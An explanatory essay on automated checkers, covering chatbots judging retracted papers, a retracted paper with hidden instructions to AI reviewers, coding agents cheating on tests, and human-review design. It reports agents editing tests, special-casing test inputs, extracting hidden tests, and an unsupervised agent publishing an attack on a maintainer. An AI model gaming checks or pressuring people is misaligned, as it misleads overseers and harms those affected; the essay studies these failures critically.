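
RetractoBot emailed Andrew Gelman because it couldn't read the sentence in which he cited a retracted paper. A language model can read it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If a model can tell that Gelman was calling the study's data bad, it might avoid many of the errors a fixed rule makes. But researchers who test language models on retracted papers have mostly studied whether the models can tell that a paper is retracted.

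To use a language model as a checker, someone writes the criteria in ordinary language and sends them to the model with the item to be checked. The model writes a reply, and a simple program extracts the verdict or score. A criterion can be looser than any list of keywords, for example whether a passage warns readers that a paper is unreliable. The reply can differ between runs because the software usually chooses among likely words partly at random, so researchers often submit the same item many times and average the scores.

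### Asking chatbots which papers are retracted

An author might paste an old reference list into a chatbot and ask which papers have been retracted. *INFORMAÇÕES ERRADAS, ACUSAÇÕES FALSAS, LINGUAGEM AMBÍGUA* (Reis, Fago and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 21 chatbots on this task, from a project led by Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil. The list had 132 papers, 100 of them by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has the most retractions on Retraction Watch's ranking of authors. Journals had retracted half of those 100. The other 32 papers were by other people called J. Boldt.

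| Papers in the list | Number | Average share called retracted | Range across chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldt's retracted papers | 50 | 42.7% | 0–94% |
| Boldt's other papers | 50 | 17.8% | 0–54% |
| Papers by other J. Boldts | 32 | 4.5% | 0–21.9% |

On these averages, a chatbot made about 21 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, a precision of roughly two-thirds. But more than a third of the papers on the list had been retracted, compared with around 0.04% of all papers. At the lower rate, a checker with the same recall that wrongly flagged 4.5% of sound papers would be right about once in 270 flags.

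The chatbots were about four times as likely to flag one of Boldt's unretracted papers as one by a namesake, and those that correctly flagged more of his retracted papers also tended to wrongly flag more of his unretracted ones (a correlation of 0.826). Some chatbots may flag more papers of every kind, but that wouldn't explain why they flagged the namesakes' papers so much less often, so they were probably also relying on what they had learned about Boldt. "Written by Joachim Boldt" is a fairly good proxy for "retracted", but nobody chose it, and a user has no way of knowing that a chatbot relies on it.

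Metze's group queried seven of the chatbots again three months later. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, some now put papers in a middle category, such as "worth double-checking". Metze considers this useless in practice. A short list of doubtful papers could save an author some work only if the papers left off it were safe to cite, and on average the chatbots had missed more than half of the retracted ones. Many chatbots also gave the good advice to check PubMed or Retraction Watch, where the user could have found the answer without a chatbot.

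Serge Horbach, who studies the sociology of science at Radboud University, found the results hardly surprising. Papers are usually retracted years after publication, and the original text doesn't mention the retraction. For a model to identify a paper as retracted, its training data must have included the notice, and the model must have linked the notice to the paper. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a collection of academic papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 115 of the 145 that the researchers checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Models also train on web pages, which may mention some of these retractions.

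A plain database lookup does much better. The same researchers drew 400 retracted papers at random. OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, included 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. This may overstate OpenAlex's accuracy if its marks come from the same list as the sample, but even a much worse database would beat the average chatbot.

### Scoring retracted papers for quality

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested whether a chatbot would take a retraction into account without being told to. They chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted or withdrawn most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. In September 2024 the researchers sent each title and abstract 30 times to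 ChatGPT 4o-mini (the 18 July 2024 version), to be scored from 1\* to 4\* against the written criteria of the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of university research.

None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. The average score was between 3\* ("internationally excellent") and 4\* ("world leading") for 73% of the papers. Only eight of the papers had drawn their first serious criticism after the model's training data ended in October 2023, so few of the retractions were too recent to appear in that data.

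A human reviewer who saw only the abstract might have done no better. The abstract of a fabricated trial describes a good trial, and some papers are retracted for reasons unrelated to their findings. The researchers left out the full text because earlier work had shown that ChatGPT's scores agree more closely with experts' scores when it sees only the title and abstract. That choice is sensible for ordinary papers, but it means ChatGPT scores each paper on its authors' own description of it.

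Two papers were entered by mistake with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and they averaged 1.01\* and 1.13\*. So the score does fall when the input includes the notice, but a notice contains no research and would deserve a low score anyway.

In the second half of the study, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethics violations, and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the 610 replies were positive, counting those that called a claim partly true or consistent with research. ChatGPT gave positive replies to the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, for example. The species is based on a single forged fossil, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. ChatGPT was more careful about medicine. It expressed doubt all ten times about five of the claims,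 three of which were about Covid-19.

ChatGPT's replies also took some effort to interpret. Two people sorted the 610 replies into categories and agreed slightly less well (0.598) than the two who classified Hsiao and Schneider's citations (0.63). Replies such as "generally supported" and "true in some contexts" can be read either way. RetractoBot's rule may be crude, but its flags don't need interpretation.

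Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* quotes Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist at HTW Berlin, who said that people also have great difficulty finding out whether a paper is retracted. She blames journals and universities for being reluctant to mark retractions properly. The disagreements between retraction databases support her point. But the papers in this test were among the most widely discussed retracted papers in the world, and a person could have searched for their status, which the model could not do.

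### Newer models and models with search

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) asked three newer models that anyone can download and run whether articles had been retracted. The models worked offline, from the title and abstract. Of 161 prominent papers retracted before October 2023, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19. When a model reported a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong.

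Given the titles and abstracts of unretracted papers, the models wrongly flagged them as retracted in only 28 of about 48,800 answers. But because just 0.04% of papers are retracted, about nine in ten flags would still be wrong. The invented forum's filter had roughly the same precision, but it caught 99% of the abuse, while these models caught about 15% of the retractions.

Some of the wrong flags came with fabricated evidence. For one sound mathematics paper, a model wrote a complete retraction notice that described plagiarism, mathematical errors and a decision under COPE's guidelines, all of them invented. A mistaken email from RetractoBot, by contrast, refers to a real retraction, which the author can look up.

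When Thelwall supplied full texts, the models also gave no answer or ignored the required format in nearly half of their replies. His sample accidentally included three retracted papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". The models got eight of their nine verdicts on these papers right, but a search for that string would have identified all three.

He then asked the models whether each full text contained any "clear errors" in its methods, and told them to leave out any they were unsure about. That instruction would restrain a human reviewer, but it had little effect on Gemma, which flagged 97% to 100% of the papers, depending on the journal. GPT OSS flagged 58% of the papers in *Humanities*, where Gemma flagged 97%. Thelwall checked 30 papers and found a plausible serious fault in only two, and he couldn't be sure about either.

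Search should help because it turns the question back into a lookup. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Hammer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. They asked each tool five questions about each paper. Two were requests for an overview and relevant articles on the paper's topic, and one was a request for a summary of the paper. The other two were whether the paper had been retracted and why. A tool passed for a given paper only if it answered all five questions correctly.

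ChatGPT 5 did best and passed on 8 of the 15. Claude passed on 7, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini on 6, Perplexity on 5 and Microsoft Copilot on 4. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, all sold specifically for research, passed on none. Asking the same question again changed the verdict on ChatGPT 4's answer 3% of the time and on Consensus's 25% of the time.

The pass mark was strict. A tool that correctly identified a retraction would still fail if it had earlier listed the paper without a warning, or had called it "heavily criticized" instead of "retracted". ChatGPT 5 could therefore probably recognise a larger share of retractions than its score of 8 out of 15. That score is still much better than no mentions in 6,510 reports, but the two studies asked such different questions that nobody can say how much of the gain came from better models and how much from search or from asking directly.

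AI tools that search for documents and write answers from them don't always warn users about retractions. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay tried one well-known retracted paper on a range of these tools. Elicit's paper finder and the "deep research" modes of several chatbots pointed out the retraction, but the assistants from SciSpace and scite summarised the paper without mentioning it. scite already had the retraction data for its Reference Check tool. The test was informal and covered only one paper, and these products change quickly.

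A model may use few retracted sources because it fails to find them, rather than because it is careful. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three models one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question came from, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers.

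These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But the fault was still present in October 2026, when McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). ChatGPT recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most relevant study, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

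### Instructions hidden in a manuscript

Unlike those retracted papers, some papers are now written to fool language models. According to Times Higher Education, Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* because it contained a hidden message to AI reviewers. The message, in white text too small for a person to read, asked for a favourable review that left out the paper's faults.

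The authors, five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed that they had put the message in their revised manuscript. It appeared in the published paper, in the section that explains where to find the data. Readers spotted it, the case spread on LinkedIn, and the publisher investigated. The corresponding author agreed to the retraction.

The trick can work because the model receives both its criteria and the manuscript as text, and it may treat a sentence in the manuscript as another instruction. The abusers who swapped letters for symbols were also writing for a checker, so both cases are adversarial Goodhart effects. But AOL's filter could not follow instructions in a post, so the abusers had to disguise each post to keep it from matching the word list. A hidden instruction is meant to replace the checker's rule, and the same sentence could go into any paper, however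 bad.

The case is good evidence that the authors thought a language model might review their paper. It doesn't show that one did, or that the message would have worked. The publisher said it retracted the paper for a breach of its editorial policies, so readers again can't tell from the retraction whether the findings are wrong.

A fixed rule could catch this version of the trick with little effort by looking for text in the background colour or in a tiny font. Instructions in visible text would be harder to catch. A search for typical phrases would flag every paper that quotes such attacks in order to study them, much as RetractoBot flags people who write about retractions.

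Authors can also write for the checker without hiding anything. If a journal scored submissions from their abstracts, as Thelwall and colleagues did, authors would soon learn which claims raise the score. Tailoring an abstract this way would be much harder to prove than white text, and it isn't clearly different from ordinary salesmanship.

### Reading the sentence around a citation

Language models seem best suited to reading the passage around a citation of a retracted paper to see whether the citing author acknowledges the problem, but none of these tests covered that. A keyword search misses an acknowledgement worded like Gelman's, but a competent reader would catch it, and a good language model probably would too.

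The accuracy the model would need depends on how many authors acknowledge the retraction. Suppose the model misses 5% of the citations that deserve a flag and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The table compares it with a rule that flags every citation. The PubMed counts come from Hsiao and Schneider, and the Wakefield counts from Suelzer and colleagues' 2019 study in *JAMA Network Open*.

| Retracted work | Citations that don't acknowledge the retraction | Citations that do | Mistakes if all are flagged | Mistakes by the model |
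|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed papers | 12,530 | 722 | 722 | 699 |
| Wakefield's paper | 142 | 360 | 360 | 43 |

On the PubMed papers, the model barely improves on a rule that involves no reading. Even if it never made a wrong flag, it would do worse than that rule once it missed more than 5.8% of the bad citations. On Wakefield's paper, it removes nearly nine-tenths of the rule's mistakes. The comparison counts wrong flags and missed bad citations equally. If a journal rejected manuscripts because of a flag, wrong flags would matter far more than missed ones, and the model would be worth using at a considerably higher miss rate.

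*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that write research, and it depends on the same judgement. In slightly simplified notation,

*R* = 1 − *u* ÷ max(1, *s*),

where *u* is the number of retracted papers the system cites without context and *s* is the number of citations that support its claims. A system with one such lapse in 500 supporting citations scores 0.998. *Dead Science Walking* concedes that a system could often reach that level just by citing broadly, since retractions are so rare, and that the score becomes informative only on topics where retractions are common. The score also rewards padding. One lapse among 20 citations gives 0.95, while adding 80 unnecessary citations raises it to 0.99 and leaves the lapse where it was.

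It seems best to use a database to determine whether a paper is retracted and a language model only to assess how the citing passage uses it. A database lookup won't produce a made-up retraction notice, and an instruction in a manuscript can't change the database's entries. Hammer and colleagues similarly recommend that developers check a chatbot's finished answers against sources such as Crossref and PubMed, because developers can't remove a retracted paper from a model already trained on it.

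The model's half of the work would still go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Unlike AOL's filter, a language model has no word list to read, so its operators can learn how it behaves only by testing it, and they have to test it again whenever the developer changes it. A model looking for acknowledgements might also accept a citation marked "since retracted" even if the author went on relying on the paper. A good first test would combine Hsiao and Schneider's 722 hand-sorted passages with a sample of the 12,530, after a person had checked that sample for acknowledgements like Gelman's.

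## AI agents graded by automated tests

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software by editing files, running commands and checking the results. Developers usually grade its work with automated tests, which are short programs that run the new code on particular inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. If every test passes, the work counts as correct and nobody has to read the code.

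Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, comes from a problem that one person reported and another fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and its edit must pass two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. The other checks that the edit hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI explained these tests in 2024 when it released a cleaned-up version of the benchmark called SWE-bench Verified.

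Developers can also train an agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its code passes tests like these. Training then optimises heavily for passing the tests, which is a proxy for the real purpose of producing working code.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value when the numbers are sorted, or the average of the middle two if the list has an even length. Three tests check the function.

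| List | Expected median |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 2.5 |

An agent that can see the tests could submit this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if numbers == [5]:
        return 5
    return 2.5
```

The function passes all three tests without finding a middle value. Given 70, 80 and 90, it returns 2.5. A fourth test would catch it, but the agent could add two more lines to pass that one too. Comparing the function with a trusted one on thousands of random lists would work much better. For most real tasks, though, the code is needed because no trusted version exists, so this comparison isn't possible.

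Honest mistakes can also pass the tests. If every test list had already been sorted, code that mistakenly left out the sorting step would have passed all three, as the fake did.

### Tests that contradict the task

Someone normally has to read the code to tell whether a pass is genuine. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by creating tasks that no agent can pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeyed would fail every task, so the share it passes is its cheating rate.

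In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, for example that 7 is not a prime number. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers for the same input. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original human fix and on the unfixed code, and dropped any task where either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, but the researchers couldn't check them this way because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions.

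| Tasks | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | GPT-5 | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | o3 | 49% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Average of all eight models | 38% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | GPT-5 | 2.9% |

More capable models generally cheated more, though Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

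The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, despite the instructions. Some wrote code that recognised a test's inputs, as the fake median function does. Others wrote code that counted how often a test had called it and returned a different answer the second time. The fourth method was to change how the program decides whether two values are equal. GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text, so a test could compare it with two different words and get a match both times. On the conflicting tasks, Anthropic's models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

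Some of this arguably isn't cheating. A programmer who finds that a test disagrees with the description might reasonably decide that the description is out of date. That could excuse some of the one-off passes, although the instructions said which to follow. It is a much weaker excuse for the conflicting tasks, because no sensible specification requires two different answers to the same question.

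A model's intentions are harder to establish. In one task, Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated setting names, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority. The model wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

These rates also don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work, because an impossible task can't be passed honestly. Agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because even a shortcut in a complicated project may require understanding a lot of code first.

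### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Agents also cheat on tasks that have honest solutions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

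METR tried to measure GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored its cheating.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
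|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts the cheats as failures, 70% if it counts them as successes, and 50% if it leaves them out. Depending on the rule, the model's time horizon is therefore shorter than eight hours, longer than eight hours or exactly eight hours.

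All three rules for handling cheating attempts have problems. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be untrue. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most, though this rule would be reasonable if cheating were spread evenly across the tasks.

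METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is probably right, but it rests on evidence from outside METR's own tests, some of it from the company that made the model. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

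OpenAI gave METR access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A monitor that reads this reasoning may spot plans to cheat, but penalising the plans it detects can teach a model to hide them. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide such plans.

### Tests that reject good work

A test suite can also fail code that does everything the task required. OpenAI tried to prevent this when it made SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the company kept 500.

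OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that required a detail missing from the description. In one task, the agent had to make a diagram-drawing program read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, but the description didn't include that name. A correct solution that used another name would fail before the tests checked anything it did.

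In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from an edit that had fixed three separate issues with a mathematical function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's audit found flaws in 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 unaudited tasks have none.

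A faulty test can also reward an agent for having seen the answer. If a test requires a name that the task description leaves out, an agent can pass only by guessing the name or already knowing it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an option called `edit_only`, and the model's chain of thought included the fact that Django, a web framework, had added this option around version 4.1. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which AI developers also use to train their models. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of task descriptions.

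OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit. By then, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken.

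A score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on broken tasks. It corresponds to 587 passes, but only 531 of the 731 tasks are sound, even on the lower count of broken tasks. If the model solved every sound task, 56 of its passes still came from broken ones, or 105 on the engineers' count, and if it missed any, the number is higher. Some of those passes may be good work that passed an unreasonable test, but others probably come from tests that check too little. The engineers said weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through, were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents put this at 4.1%.

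The same benchmark can reject good work and accept bad work. These errors push scores in opposite directions, by amounts that vary between models, so adding a few points to a score can't correct it.

### What maintainers would accept

Another way to judge the tests is to ask the people who maintain the software. In open-source projects, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the official code. In a study published in March, METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI models. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

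The reviewers also looked at 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. Some of the rejected code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Some worked, but the maintainers objected to its style or quality.

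An agent in this study got one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The study shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean maintainers would merge 60% of the agent's work without revisions.

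METR also had the maintainers review 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found that the tests had rejected good work on only one of those problems. Two differences could explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. It also judged the tests themselves, while METR's maintainers judged particular solutions, and a solution that fails an unfair test may be wrong for other reasons.

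### The matplotlib case

Maintainers may also turn down a pull request for reasons unrelated to its code. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Like many open-source projects, matplotlib had been receiving more poor contributions written with AI than its reviewers could easily handle. Its maintainers therefore adopted a policy requiring a human in the loop for any new code, who must be able to show that they understand the change.

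In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to speed up some of the library's code. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running agents unattended. According to the agent's blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first replaced all 52 uses of one function without checking them individually. The project's automated tests failed almost immediately, because the replacement handles some data differently. The agent cut the change down to nine replacements, and the tests passed.

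Shambaugh closed the pull request because the task was meant for human contributors. Willison (2026) notes that the project had labelled the task a "Good first issue" and that the potential gain in speed was minor. About half an hour later the agent replied, "Judge the code, not the coder," in a comment quoted by the blogger DeepakNess. The comment linked to a post of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh, accused him of prejudice and claimed he felt threatened by AI. The agent had looked him up online, and Shambaugh says the post presented made-up details as facts.

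A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), put the complaint in general terms: "Open source is supposed to be about code quality, not contributor identity." The complaint has some merit. Shambaugh didn't say the code was wrong, and a rule based on who wrote the code will sometimes exclude good work. If the only purpose of reviewing pull requests were to make matplotlib faster, closing this one might well have been a mistake.

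In his reply on the pull request, Shambaugh said that speed is only one of the project's goals. The maintainers also have to consider the work of reviewing, trust between contributors and the health of the community. They set aside easy tasks so that new programmers can learn how to contribute. An agent that completes one of these tasks takes that chance away from a newcomer, however good its code is, and no automated test could have measured that loss.

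The policy is still crude, because it could exclude a careful agent and let in a person who has learned to give convincing answers about code they didn't write. In this case, though, it seems to have worked as intended, since by the operator's account nobody was supervising the agent closely.

The operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". They said they hadn't told the agent to attack Shambaugh and hadn't read the post before it went online. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. A file defining the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator wasn't sure when the line about standing down had been added.

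Nobody has independently confirmed this account. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh analysed the agent's activity log, which shows 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack published eight hours in. No person would have done all that by hand, but an operator could still have sent the agent a single instruction to retaliate. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He later told the Casualty Actuarial Society that he thought the operator's claim was more likely true than not.

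The agent was blocked by a person, Shambaugh, and put pressure on him rather than cheating on matplotlib's tests, so this wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense. Shambaugh sees the post as an attempt to bully code into the library by damaging his reputation. It didn't work on him, but he thinks it would have worked on somebody with more to hide. The agent later apologised but kept sending pull requests to other projects.

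### Which fixes reduce cheating

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating on their impossible tasks. The table gives results for the conflicting versions.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
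| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| No repeat submissions | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

On LiveCodeBench, the looser instructions told the agent to follow the description and leave the tests alone. The strictest also told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape the code to fit the tests. The stricter wording helped, and it made no significant difference to performance on the original tasks. It helped much less on SWE-bench, where the agent works on a whole project, so a developer can't assume that wording that works on a short problem will work on a long one.

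The option to stop worked much better on SWE-bench. An agent that found an error in the task could end the attempt immediately by submitting a phrase asking for human intervention. Without that option, the agent received another report of failed tests and had to continue, even if it had correctly explained that the task was impossible. The option slightly reduced performance on the original tasks, and it helped Opus 4.1 much less than the two OpenAI models.

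Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. In most of the remaining passes, the agent had written code general enough to handle unexpected tests. But agents also did worse on the original benchmark, since they could no longer use the tests to find out what the task required. SWE-bench normally hides its tests, and OpenAI found that many of them reject correct solutions. If a test requires the name `get_annotation`, an agent that can see the test can use that name. Hiding the tests therefore makes it more important for the task description to include everything they check.

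The tests also have to stay hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about METR's hidden tests, so keeping tests out of the agent's folder may not be enough.

Letting agents read the tests but not change them is a compromise that restored performance on the original tasks. It worked well for Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but an agent can still write code that recognises the test inputs, as in the median example.

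A second language model can check an agent's work for cheating afterwards. Zhong and colleagues tested monitors of this kind, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. One monitor accepted Opus 4.1's explanation about backward compatibility.

None of these studies measured how much human spot checks reduce cheating, but their results suggest that people would catch much of it and miss some. Three engineers checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified and still missed at least 82 faulty ones, and METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human fixes that their own projects had already merged.

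Even so, a spot check can reveal that a score is inflated without anyone reading all the code. If a share *c* of the passes are cheats and a reviewer recognises a share *s* of the cheats they read, the chance of finding at least one in *k* randomly chosen passes is about

1 − (1 − *cs*)ᵏ.

If an agent cheated on 5% of the tasks it passed, a reviewer who recognises every cheat would need to read 59 of its passing solutions for a 95% chance of finding one. A reviewer who recognises two-thirds of cheats would need to read 89. Finding one would give the developer a reason to fix the tests before training the agent on them again, though it wouldn't identify the other cheats.

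## Human review: what it catches and how to design it

Human review, such as reading a sample of an agent's code, is the usual remedy for a check that makes mistakes. Organisations often promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, an automated system's decisions. How much that person helps depends partly on where in the process they work, because that determines which mistakes they see.

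### Four places for a person

A reviewer can approve each action before the system takes it, as a programmer does when a coding agent asks permission to run a command. In the invented forum, a moderator would read every flagged post before deleting any. An approver can stop a wrong flag before it does harm, but sees only what the checker flags. A perfect moderator would save all 999 harmless posts but miss the one abusive post that the filter passed. Once the abusers learned to swap letters for symbols, 80 abusive posts would stay up even if the moderator judged every flagged post correctly.

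A reviewer can also hear appeals after the action. People rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour, so appeals mostly reveal wrong flags. Even then, the person affected has to hear about the decision, understand it and have the energy to fight it. Reviewers may also be rushed. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, says the people who oversee Gmail's account bans have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Winning an appeal may also correct one case without changing the rule, as it did for the Robodebt recipients who won at the tribunal.

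An auditor checks a sample of the system's decisions. If the sample includes passed items, the auditor can find misses that reviewing flags would not reveal. But misses are often rare among passed items. In the forum, 80 of the 98,981 posts that the filter passed are abusive, so an auditor would have to read about 3,700 random posts for a 95% chance of finding even one. Starting with posts that other users have reported would be much quicker, but the auditor couldn't use that sample to estimate how common misses are overall.

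Finally, someone can be responsible for the rule itself, with the power to change it or switch it off. This person doesn't need to look at individual items, but only they can stop the same mistake from happening again.

| The person's job | Wrong flags they can catch | Wrongly passed items they can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Any, before they do harm | None |
| Hearing appeals | Those that somebody contests | Almost none |
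| Auditing a sample | Those in the sample | Those in the sample, if it includes passed items |
| Owning the rule | Every future case of a known fault | Every future case of a known fault |

The word "known" matters in the last row because an owner who never receives the results of appeals and audits can fix the rule but has no reason to think it needs fixing.

### When a flag is worth reviewing

Reviewing every flag is expensive, so someone has to decide which ones a person should see. Write *q* for the chance that a flag is wrong, *H* for the harm of acting on a wrong flag, *s* for the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* for the cost of the review. Harm and cost need the same unit, such as dollars. A review is worth doing when

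*s* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose 5% of flags are wrong and a review costs 2.

| Harm of acting on a wrong flag | Harm prevented per review, if the reviewer catches every error | Harm prevented per review, if the reviewer catches a third |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 1.67 |

At a harm of 10, neither a perfect reviewer nor one who catches a third of errors prevents enough harm to cover the review cost of 2. At a harm of 100, only the perfect reviewer does, because a reviewer has to catch more than 40% of errors to be worth the cost. The break-even harm is 40 for the perfect reviewer and 120 for the weaker one.

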